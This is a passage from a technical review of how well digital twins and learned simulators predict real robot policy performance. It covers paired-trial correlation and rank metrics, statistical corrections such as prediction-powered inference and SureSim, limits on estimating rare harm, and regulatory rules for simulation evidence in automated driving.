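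Studies differ in how closely they match starting positions between the twin and the hardware. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, chose a fixed set of object positions and rotations in the simulator. An operator then placed the real objects to match, using the simulated scene overlaid on the live camera image as a guide. Ranawaka and colleagues, whose SimFoundry system builds a twin from a single video, divided each object's area of the table into a five-by-five grid and ran 25 trials, one from each grid position. They used the same range of positions in the twin and on hardware but deliberately did not match every trial, so that the results would not depend on particular arm poses. Their success rates can therefore be compared, but their individual runs cannot.

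Trials in the twin and on hardware also need the same definition of success. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people judged the real trials, while the simulator applied a rule to the objects' exact positions. A plush toy counted as packed only if no arm or leg stuck out of the box. If the people had been more lenient than the rule, the difference would have looked like an error in the simulated physics.

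Studies also differ in what they mean by "the same policy". Zhang and colleagues trained every policy on recordings from the real robot and ran the unchanged network in the simulator. Other teams train two networks with the same design and training method, one on real recordings and the other on simulated ones. If the two networks' success rates agree, the twin is useful for comparing training methods. But these trials are weaker evidence about how the network that will control the robot will behave, because that network has never run in the twin.

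### Correlation and rank violation

Let $x_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $y_i$ its simulated one, with $N$ policies and averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

It is 1 if all points lie on such a line and about 0 if the two sets of scores have no linear relation. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures the cost of ranking policies wrongly:

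$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |x_i-x_j|\cdot \mathbf 1\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big].$$

For each policy, this formula takes the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and finds the largest gap in real performance between it and any of them. It then averages these gaps over all policies. A perfect ranking gives zero, and swapping two policies that are almost equally good in reality adds little to the score.

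Take four invented policies whose simulated scores are all 20 points too high.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 90% |

The real scores differ from their average of 55 by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points, and the simulated scores differ from their average of 75 by the same amounts. The top of the fraction is therefore 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500, the bottom is $\sqrt{500}\times\sqrt{500} = 500$, and $r = 1$. No pair is in the wrong order, so the MMRV is 0. If C had scored 90% and D 80% in simulation, $r$ would fall to 0.8. C and D would each have a violation of 0.10, for an MMRV of 0.20/4 = 0.05.

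The twin in the table scores perfectly on both measures, and a developer using it to choose a policy would correctly choose D. But D fails in 30% of real attempts and only 10% of simulated ones, so a risk estimate based on the twin would be too low by a factor of three. A risk assessor therefore also needs the average gap between the paired scores, which is 20 points here. Statistical methods such as SureSim can correct such a gap using some real trials.

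### Good rankings with wrong levels

Soft objects are hard to model in a twin because they have no joints to fit. Zhang and colleagues represent a plush toy or a rope as a cloud of small masses, with a spring between any two that are closer than a threshold distance. Someone handles the object in front of a camera, and an optimiser adjusts the threshold and the stiffness of each spring until the simulated object moves like the one in the video. The simulated gripper holds the object by friction alone, whereas many simulators attach the object to the fingers.

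The scene's appearance comes from Gaussian splats made with a phone. The phone's colours differ from those of the robot's camera, so the team takes pairs of images from the same viewpoint and fits a quadratic function that converts one camera's colours into the other's.

Four types of policy were tested at several training checkpoints on packing a plush sloth, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block into position. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly and tended to rise together as training progressed. For the rope and block tasks, success rates in IsaacLab, a standard simulator, correlated substantially less with real ones.

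SimFoundry relies much less on measurement and uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate each object's mass and friction. Ranawaka and colleagues nevertheless report a mean correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks. They ran five general-purpose policies unchanged on four easier tasks, such as putting a cup in a bowl. For three harder, multi-step tasks, they trained three of the five policies further on 50 real demonstrations per task.

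The correlation is almost the same for the two groups of tasks, averaging 0.92 for the easier ones and 0.90 for the harder ones. The levels are not. On the easier tasks, simulated and real success rates differ by 9 points on average, and on the harder ones by 36. In one harder task, the robot had to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close it. The three policies succeeded in 48%, 60% and 32% of real trials but only 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The order is right, so the MMRV is zero, and the correlation is 0.915. (With three policies, that is modest evidence. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.)

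A further experiment traced much of the error in this task to the drawer. When the simulated trials started with the drawer already open, the three success rates rose to 52%, 76% and 36%. The first policy had succeeded in only 4% of simulated trials when it had to open the drawer itself, but it completed the whole task in 48% of real trials. The twin's drawer was apparently much harder to open than the real one. Engineers can use paired trials in this way to find which part of a twin needs another bench measurement.

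How well a twin predicts real results depends heavily on how it is built. Ranawaka and colleagues also rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS, a rival system, and ran the same policies. The mean correlation between simulated and real results was lower by more than 0.59. For the cup and bowl it was negative, because the policy with the worst real result, 68%, had the best simulated one, 76%. On one task, every policy scored zero in simulation, so the correlation is undefined. Ranawaka and colleagues did not first train each policy briefly on simulated images, as PolaRiS's developers recommend, so their result applies only to PolaRiS with unadapted policies.

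### Averages over tasks and separately trained policies

Averaging over tasks can make a twin look more accurate than it is. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four types of policy on setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. They trained separate networks for simulation and hardware, using 100 simulated demonstrations per task for the former and 50 real ones for the latter. They tested each policy with familiar scenes and objects, then with an unfamiliar scene, an unfamiliar object, and both together, running 100 simulated and 20 real trials in each setting.

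The reported correlation of 0.91 comes from 16 pairs of scores, each averaged over the three tasks. Across the 48 separate results in the paper's tables, the correlation is 0.80. Random variation in sets of only 20 real trials explains some of the drop, but averaging also cancels out errors in opposite directions. For the policy SmolVLA, with an unfamiliar scene and object, the simulated score was 15 points too low for the tableware, 31 too low for the microwave and 33 too high for the cloth. Averaged over the tasks, it was 4 points too low. An assessor who wants to know whether the robot can safely fold laundry needs the error for the cloth task.

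In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement of any study here. They tested six policies on seven tabletop tasks with a two-armed humanoid, running 20 real and 200 simulated trials of each policy on each task. To obtain simulated training data, they replayed real recordings in the twin, and when a replay failed, they shifted the object's starting position slightly and tried again. They then trained one network on the real recordings and another on the successful replays. Real and simulated success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and never by more than 7.

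The twin's scores for the three stronger policies differed from the real scores by an average of 2.5 points, which is closer than chance would normally allow. At a true success rate of 60%, the results of 20 independent trials have a standard deviation of 11 points, so even a perfect twin's scores would have differed from the real ones by almost 9 points on average. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on gaps this small.

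The correlations and gaps in this table come from the papers' full results.

| Study | Trials per result (real / simulated) | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 25 / 25 | 0.91, mean of seven tasks | 17 points |
| Lu and colleagues | 20 / 100 | 0.91 for task averages, 0.80 for separate results | 17 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 / 200 | above 0.99 | 2 points |

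In *JoyAI-Sim*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked their twin at two levels, using a robot that tidies a study desk and a living-room table. They first replayed the commands from 100 recordings of the real robot at the desk on the simulated robot. In about 90% of cases, the objects ended up in the same target places. This test uses no policy or camera images, so it checks only the physics and the control software.

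Liu and colleagues then compared checkpoints' scores in the twin and on the real robot and found a correlation of 0.89. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.78, so the twin put some checkpoints in the wrong order. They therefore use the twin to screen out weak checkpoints before a final test on the real robot. With 64 simulations running at once, they could complete 128 trials an hour, compared with 40 on the hardware.

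### The same result by different means

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares individual runs as well as success rates. The company trained one policy entirely on real recordings and ran it on eight tasks, both in the twin and on hardware. Because there was only one policy, the correlation between twin and hardware results is calculated across tasks. It shows whether tasks that are hard in reality are also hard in the twin, but not whether results in the twin distinguish good policies from bad ones.

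For five ordinary tasks, such as sorting fruit and pressing buttons in order, the correlation between success rates in the twin and on hardware was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when the company included three tasks that need precision: placing a pair of glasses on a stand, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking three cups. The report's headline correlation of 0.84 uses a different score, which gives partial credit for completed steps. With that score, the correlation for the five ordinary tasks alone was 0.99.

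The policy completed the glasses task in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones. In the twin, the robot's first attempt to place the glasses was usually slightly off, which could fold their legs. The policy had never encountered folded glasses in training and could not recover. The real robot mostly avoided this situation.

In another task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the success rates were fairly close, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, even though the twin simulated the grasp poorly. In nearly every run, the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten. This was the same sort of error as in the glasses task, but a missed spoon stays on the table, so the policy could keep trying until it succeeded.

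Success rate is therefore an insensitive test of a twin when the task allows retries. Risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a small chance of knocking something over or pinching a finger, ten attempts carry nearly ten times the risk of one. An engineer who used this twin's contact counts would have overestimated the danger of the spoon task, even though the success rates were fairly close.

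Comparing whole runs can reveal such differences. Wang and colleagues had vision-language models compare pairs of simulated videos and choose the better performance. The models' choices matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of cases. In one pair, both robots succeeded, but one used a single smooth movement and the other first failed a grasp. The team used this method to rank policies. Comparing a real video with its simulated partner in the same way would probably have revealed the ten attempts at the spoon.

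### Learned video simulators

Learned video simulators, such as Google DeepMind's Veo-based evaluator, are a second type of twin. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, describe one that runs on a single graphics card at 15 frames a second. It predicts the next camera image $\hat o_t$ from the last $N$ images and the robot's actions:

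$$\hat o_t = f\big(o_{t-N},\dots,o_{t-1};\; a_{t-N},\dots,a_{t-1}\big).$$

They train it in two stages. One network first learns to compress each image into a small array of numbers and rebuild the image from it. A second network then learns to predict the next array from earlier arrays and actions. To test a policy, they give the simulator a real starting image and let the policy act on the generated images, as DeepMind's team did with Veo.

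Every prediction becomes part of the input for later ones, so errors can build up. Wang, Syed and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier arrays during training to teach the network to handle imperfect input. Their simulator's images stay coherent for more than ten minutes, although a coherent video can still be wrong about what the robot would have done.

The team used a two-armed robot on six real tasks, including grasping a mug, packing a box and sweeping a pile of small objects. Simulated and real performance correlated strongly across tasks and training checkpoints. Piles of loose objects are very hard work to model with explicit physics, so learned simulators may be most useful for tasks that involve them.

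A learned simulator could easily be too optimistic. If most of its training recordings show competent work, they include few examples of a mug slipping out of a gripper, so the simulator may generate a video of the mug being lifted even after a poor grasp. The training objective adds to the problem because it rewards similarity between whole compressed images and gives no special weight to the few details that decide whether the grasp held. Recordings of aimless or clumsy movement should help, since they contain more misses. A high correlation would not rule out optimism, because $r$ would still be 1 if the simulator scored every policy 20 points too high, as in the four-policy example.

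Wang, Syed and colleagues describe evaluators like DeepMind's as a way to assess safety as well as performance, in both ordinary and out-of-distribution scenes. An engineer can test safety by adding a child's hand or a knife to the picture without endangering anyone. But the output is only video, so it may show the gripper closing on the hand without giving a contact force from which to estimate the injury.

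### Small mismatches and fine comparisons

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a policy is a few points better than the old one. One objection to using a twin for this is that small mismatches between the twin and the real setup can change the results by more than a few points. Liu and colleagues warn that fragile starting conditions, inaccurate objects or physics, and badly chosen success rules can all change a simulated success rate even when the policy is no better or worse. In the replays for *R2S-Eval*, a small error in an object's starting position changed the moment of contact, and a recording that had succeeded on the real robot then failed in the twin.

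Write the simulated score as $y_i = x_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the twin's error for policy $i$. The simulated difference between two policies is then

$$y_1 - y_2 = (x_1 - x_2) + (b_1 - b_2).$$

The twin in the four-policy example ranked the policies perfectly because its error was the same for each and so cancelled out when they were compared. An error that affects one policy more than another distorts the comparison. On SimFoundry's cup-and-bowl task, π0 succeeded in 88% of real trials and GR00T N1.7 in 92%, a difference of one trial in 25. In the twin they scored 56% and 92%, so the order was right but a negligible difference became a gap of 36 percentage points.

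The usual reply is that engineers should not depend on one exact copy of a scene. They can test each policy in many varied scenes, including digital cousins, so that an error peculiar to one scene has little influence on the average. Suppose each scene has its own random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and all scenes share an error $\beta$. The typical error of an average over $n$ scenes is

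$$\sqrt{\beta^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With $\sigma = 15$ points and $\beta = 10$, one scene gives a typical error of 18 points, and 25 scenes reduce it to 10.4. More scenes cannot bring it below 10, because varying the furniture doesn't correct a physics error that all the scenes share.

The cloth results from Lu and colleagues fit this pattern. The team varied scenes and objects widely but simulated all cloth motion with the same method. The simulated score was higher than the real one in all 16 combinations of policy and setting, by 19 points on average. Training the real and simulated networks separately may also have contributed to the gap.

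A policy can be extremely sensitive to its surroundings. In one of X Square Robot's simulated tests, the company's strongest policy put a cup on a plate in 90% of trials under conditions like those in its training, but in none when the scene, objects and robot set-up varied more widely. Tests in an exact copy of the training scene would not have revealed this weakness.

However, the evidence that cousins are better than exact twins comes mostly from training. Lu and colleagues added 50 simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones and tested the resulting policies in unfamiliar real scenes. The policies succeeded 33% of the time with demonstrations from an exact twin and 55% with demonstrations from cousins. None of these studies compares whether scores from an exact twin or scores averaged over cousins are closer to the real results. For now, varied scenes are a sensible precaution for choosing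 between policies, but nobody has shown that they improve an estimate of failure at a particular site.

### What success rates leave out

All these studies measure how often a robot completes a task, so a robot that gives up and stands still gets the same score as one that sweeps a glass off the table. In *JoyAI-Sim*, a safety stop makes the tidying robot's whole attempt a failure, but so does leaving an object in the wrong tray, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

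The simulator for that robot also records collisions, safety stops and the size of placement errors. Liu and colleagues use these records to diagnose policies, but the correlation of 0.89 covers only success rates. The twin's collision counts could be much too high or too low without affecting it. *R2S-Eval* offers a little evidence that robots fail in similar ways in the twin and on hardware. In both, failing robots either trembled almost on the spot or swung back and forth in large movements. The paper describes this similarity but does not measure it.

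Engineers could use the same design to test predictions about harm. They would count collisions in the twin and on hardware, or measure the force on a padded dummy hand, and compare the results as they now compare success rates. This would work for frequent minor contacts, but 20 or 25 real trials per policy are far too few to test the twin's predictions about rare harms. If a robot injures someone once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 98% chance that 25 trials will pass without an injury.

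## How many real trials must accompany the simulated ones

Paired trials measure how far off a twin's success rates are, but they take up the robot's time, so engineers want to run as few as possible and simulate the rest. The number they need depends on how well the twin predicts individual trials and how rare failures are.

### Correcting the simulated average

Let $Y$ be the robot's real score in some situation, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and let $f$ be the twin's score in the same situation. The average real score over all situations is

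$$\mathbb E[Y] = \mathbb E[f] + \mathbb E[Y-f].$$

Simulation alone can supply the average of $f$, as precisely as anyone likes. Only trials on the robot can supply the average error, $Y-f$. With $n$ paired trials and $N$ further simulations, whose scores are $f'_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for any small set of measurements that comes with a larger set of predictions from a machine-learning model. For a robot, the twin's scores are the predictions.

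Suppose an arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 88% of the time in the twin and 76% of the time on the real table. The twin overestimated success by 12 points on the pairs, so the estimate of the real success rate is 90 − 12 = 78%. Equivalently, the engineer can start with the real 76% and add 2 points, because the 50 paired situations had a slightly lower simulated success rate than the full set (88% against 90%).

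The estimate is unbiased because the twin's average cancels out. The expected value of the simulated mean is $\mathbb E[f]$ and that of the correction is $\mathbb E[Y]-\mathbb E[f]$, which add up to $\mathbb E[Y]$ even if the twin returns random numbers. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions reduce precision but not validity, provided that the data used for the correction were not also used to produce the predictions. If an engineer tunes her twin until it reproduces the 50 real results and then measures its error on those 50, she will find almost no error and underestimate the twin's error elsewhere, so she needs fresh trials for the correction.

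### When the simulations help

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N},$$

whereas the average of $n$ real trials alone has variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. With plenty of simulations the last term all but vanishes, so the twin helps only if its error varies less than the real outcomes do. If the real and simulated scores have standard deviations $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ and correlation $\rho$, then

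$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f < \sigma_Y^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

When the two sets of scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

This correlation is calculated across individual trials of one policy. The correlations of around 0.9 reported in paired-trial studies are mostly calculated from the success rates of different policies, and a twin can rank policies well without predicting which trials will fail.

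In the example, the arm failed 6 of the 50 paired trials in the twin and 12 on the real table. The estimate is 78% regardless of which trials failed, but its precision depends on how many of the trials that failed in the twin also failed on the real table.

| Simulated failures that were also real failures | Correlation | Typical error of the estimate | Real trials alone that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
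| 6 of 6 | 0.66 | 4.7 points | 83 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.22 | 6.8 points | 40 |
| 0 of 6 | −0.21 | 8.4 points | 26 |

The estimate from the 50 real trials alone has a typical error of 6.0 points. If all six failures match, the simulations are worth 33 extra real trials. If only three match, the engineer would get a better estimate by ignoring the twin.

The same variances determine how many real trials a given precision requires. Without a twin, a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points requires about 280 real trials. With a twin and unlimited simulations, it requires about 160 pairs if the failures match as they do in the top row, and about 530 if they match as they do in the bottom row.

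### SureSim on a real arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the correction to a Franka Panda arm and named the method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used a commercial tool to build a 3D model of each from a single image. For the additional simulations, they took simulated objects from a public library and left out kinds, such as plates, that were missing from the real collection.

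The team tested two policies, a diffusion policy and π0. A diffusion policy produces a movement by gradually removing the noise from a random one. This one had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the team also tested it on the other objects. π0 is a general-purpose policy, which the team trained further on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. A real trial scored 0 for no grasp, 0.25 if the object slipped, 0.5 for a firm grasp, 0.75 if the arm then failed to release the object over the target, and 1 for complete success.

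A single real run and a single simulated run from the same position often give different results by chance, because a small shift of the object can change the outcome and the diffusion policy is partly random. The team therefore used the same random seed in both runs. They also ran the twin from 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real starting position and averaged the scores. Both steps make the twin's score a better predictor without using more robot time.

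They used a method based on betting to get a confidence interval that holds for small samples. For each possible average $m$, the program simulates a gambler who bets, trial after trial, that the scores will be higher or lower than $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake tenfold. The program rejects every $m$ for which the gambler's stake grows tenfold, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence interval. The method's only assumption about the scores is that they lie between known limits.

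Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials in each test and calculated how many real trials would have given an equally narrow interval without simulation.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
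| π0, three of the four positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

With 700 more simulations, the interval for the diffusion policy narrowed from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the policy's 60 "trials" was the average of five real runs with one object, so the arm made 300 runs.

The savings are smaller than you would expect from the variances. For the diffusion policy, the variance of the difference is about half that of the real scores, which in a large sample would save nearly half of the trials. Part of the shortfall arises because the interval must come with a guarantee at small sample sizes. A real score lies between 0 and 1, but a difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the interval has to allow for a wider range.

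With π0 and four starting positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 further simulations. The 60 pairs limited how narrow it could get, so only more real trials could narrow it further.

The third test was the same as the second, except that it left out the hardest starting position. From the other three, π0 averaged 0.98 on the real table, and the twin did not predict the few failures that occurred. This is a problem for risk assessment, because a policy that is nearly ready for use should fail rarely, and the twin then adds the least information to a count of real trials.

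*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares the corrected estimates with a much larger set of real trials. The task was for a Franka Panda arm to pick up a model of the letter E. For each of two policies, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations, three separate sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 real trials as a reference.

| Policy | 20 real trials alone, three sets | Corrected estimates, three sets | 300 real trials |
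|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60% |

The correction reduced the largest error from 10 points to 6 for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0. It also brought the estimates closer together, although all three for π0.5 were too high. Three sets per policy are too few to measure the spread reliably, and the reference has a typical error of almost 3 points.

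### Weighting the twin, and the dispute over control variates

The basic correction can make an estimate worse because it gives the twin full weight. A more flexible version multiplies the twin's scores by a weight $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\beta f_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j.$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the twin. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the weight automatically from the data and find that the result is essentially never worse than either extreme. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reach the same formula from control variates, an older technique that reduces the noise in an average by subtracting a correlated quantity whose own average is known. They show that the best weight gives a variance of

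$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

The threshold of 0.5 no longer applies, since any correlation now reduces the variance at least a little. With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 25% and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 81%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives, which they replayed in a simulator that reconstructs the scene from the car's sensor data. One measure was the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and using 138 real-simulated pairs with 781 further simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Reaching the same variance with real drives alone would have required 807 samples.

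The result was the opposite for a robot dog. The team measured how far its speed strayed from the commanded speed in 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, and the correlation between the real and simulated errors was 0.07. Adding 400 simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a correction that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. Even then, the variance was only about 6% lower than with all 200 real runs alone, because the 50 pairs used for training couldn't also be used in the estimate.

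Badithela and colleagues accept the weighted estimate but object to the confidence intervals that Luo and colleagues put around it. Those intervals rest on Chebyshev's inequality,

$$P\big(|\hat\mu_\beta-\mu|\ge a\big)\le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_\beta)}{a^2},$$

which needs the true variance or something larger. In practice the engineer has only an estimate of the variance, and she gets it from the same few pairs that she used to choose $\beta$. The chosen weight suits the accidents of those pairs, so the estimated variance tends to be too small and the interval too narrow. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a very small bias from reusing the pairs and suggest choosing the weight on separate data. Badithela and colleagues reply that even an unbiased estimate of the variance will sometimes fall below the true value, and the guarantee then fails.

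They tested the objection with two simulators that differed only in lighting, one of which stood in for the real world. The correlation between the two was 0.97. As they added simulations, a smaller share of the control-variate intervals contained the true average. Trials with artificial random numbers and 100 pairs gave the same result. The control-variate intervals were narrower than SureSim's mainly when they missed the true average too often. At 99% confidence, by exception, they were both narrower and valid, but an engineer cannot tell beforehand whether her problem is such a case.

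Chebyshev intervals also become very wide at high confidence. Their width grows with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, so moving from 90% to 99.99% confidence makes them 32 times as wide. The width of SureSim's intervals grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so the same change makes them at most about four times as wide. SureSim's intervals are better for a safety argument. Control variates remain useful for quick comparisons during development and for measurements with no upper limit, where SureSim's intervals do not apply.

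### Real trials must match working conditions

All these guarantees assume that the real trials are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. Researchers can arrange this in the laboratory by defining the situations themselves, but they don't choose what a robot meets at work. Badithela and colleagues treated their 120 toy kitchen items as representative of the objects they cared about, but note that a proper application would need a far larger collection of real objects with matching 3D models.

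Suppose a twin overstates a delivery robot's success rate by 4 percentage points on dry pavement and by 30 on wet pavement, and the pavement is wet a fifth of the time. An engineer includes rain in her simulations but runs all the paired trials on dry days, so she subtracts 4 points from the simulated success rate. The right correction is $0.8\times4+0.2\times30=9.2$ points, so her estimate is 5.2 points too high. Running more dry trials would narrow the interval around her estimate but would not remove this error.

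She can fix this by running some pairs in the rain and weighting them by how often it rains. This works for conditions that she has thought of and can reproduce, but not for a condition absent from every real trial.

Luo and colleagues point out that teams tend to collect data on interesting or dangerous scenarios, so a plain average is misleading unless they reweight the data, as in importance sampling. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a model of how performance depends on camera viewpoint, table height and object position, and uses it to choose up to 100 real trials. This can save robot time, but the estimate then depends partly on the fitted model.

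A correction also applies to only one policy. Since a twin's error can differ greatly between two policies, a software update requires new paired trials.

### Rare harm and the rule of three

For a failure that has never happened in testing, statisticians use the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves this chance at 5% or more satisfies

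$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Sixty clean trials give a limit of 5%, and 300 give 1%. Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tasks without an injury. At the 40 trials an hour that *JoyAI-Sim* reports on hardware, one robot would have to work continuously for more than eight years. A single injury in that time would raise the limit to about $4.7/n$ and the number of tasks needed to about 4.7 million.

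Adding simulations to the real trials barely changes this. Any real injury either also occurs in the twin's version of the same task or does not, so

$$P(\text{real injury}) \le P(\text{simulated injury}) + P(\text{real injury without a simulated one}).$$

A billion simulations could estimate the twin's injury rate precisely, but only paired trials can put an upper bound on the probability of an injury that the twin misses. The rule of three applies to these trials too, so after 50 pairs without an injury, that probability could still be almost 6%. The average correction on those pairs is zero, so the estimate equals the twin's injury rate, whether or not that rate is right. Rare-event simulation can estimate the twin's injury rate with fewer runs, but it does not reduce the number of real trials needed to check the twin.

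The correction therefore works well for estimating average success, where a hundred or so pairs can give an estimate accurate to within several percentage points, but it works poorly for rare harm. Luo and colleagues likewise limit their method to averages and leave extreme outcomes to future work.

The same calculation for road vehicles requires far more testing. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that an automated car does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo (2020), which describes how the company decides that a vehicle is ready, cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND of hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of miles. By then, Waymo had driven 20 million miles in self-driving mode on public roads, 74,000 of them without a human driver. Even with no deaths in those 20 million miles,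 the upper limit from the rule of three would have been 15 times the human death rate.

Waymo had also run billions of simulated miles, but it concluded that neither simulation nor driving alone gives enough information for a confident decision. It used simulation to cover more situations and real driving to make the results credible. It also tested some of the simulator's assumptions on a closed track, such as whether the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one under the same command. Such checks give engineers a reason to trust the twin in situations too dangerous or rare for paired trials. However, they only test whether the simulator reproduces particular mechanisms, so they cannot yield a 95% limit on the rate of harm.

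### What regulators require of simulation

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a manufacturer that submits simulation results as evidence to show that its tools are credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces measured data
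- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, which includes the training and experience that its users need
- fitness for purpose, given the operational design domain and the claim the manufacturer wants to support.

Manufacturers have to check the code, examine how sensitive the results are to the inputs, compare the results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. Paired trials mainly test accuracy.

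The United Nations' forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* compares the two versions of the rules. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries to write into their own law, including those that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

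According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both drafts rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough). A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own mix of real and simulated trials.

A UN amendment proposed on 10 June 2026 would require manufacturers to state the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' entry for the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes accompanying advice on how to assess a simulation's credibility.

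Regulators have not settled how large a margin to add for a simulator's errors. In May 2026, a workshop discussed wider use of virtual testing in vehicle approval, with the new automated-driving rules as the preferred model. The feedback in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement. A confidence interval from paired trials could supply such a margin for an average score, but the interval would be too wide to be useful for rare injuries.

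## Theory: what a twin can and cannot say about what would have happened

Paired trials show how often a controller fails. After a crash, people usually want to know whether a different controller would have avoided it. No number of trials can show that directly, because the robot ran only one controller at that moment. Statisticians write $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ for the outcomes under controllers A and B. If the robot ran A, then $Y(A)$ is the outcome that happened and $Y(B)$ is the counterfactual. Statisticians call the impossibility of observing both the fundamental problem of causal inference.

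Repeating the situation on real hardware only approximates the missing outcome. *FactoryBench* (2026) recorded an industrial machine in one normal run and in several runs with a fault introduced at a chosen moment, using the same object, load and settings. The sensor readings diverged slightly even before the fault, so the researchers kept the faulty run whose early readings best matched the normal run. Learned policies also vary between runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten object placements and found that the result on any single placement was only weakly repeatable. If B succeeds in a re-creation of the situation where A failed, the success may be due to chance.

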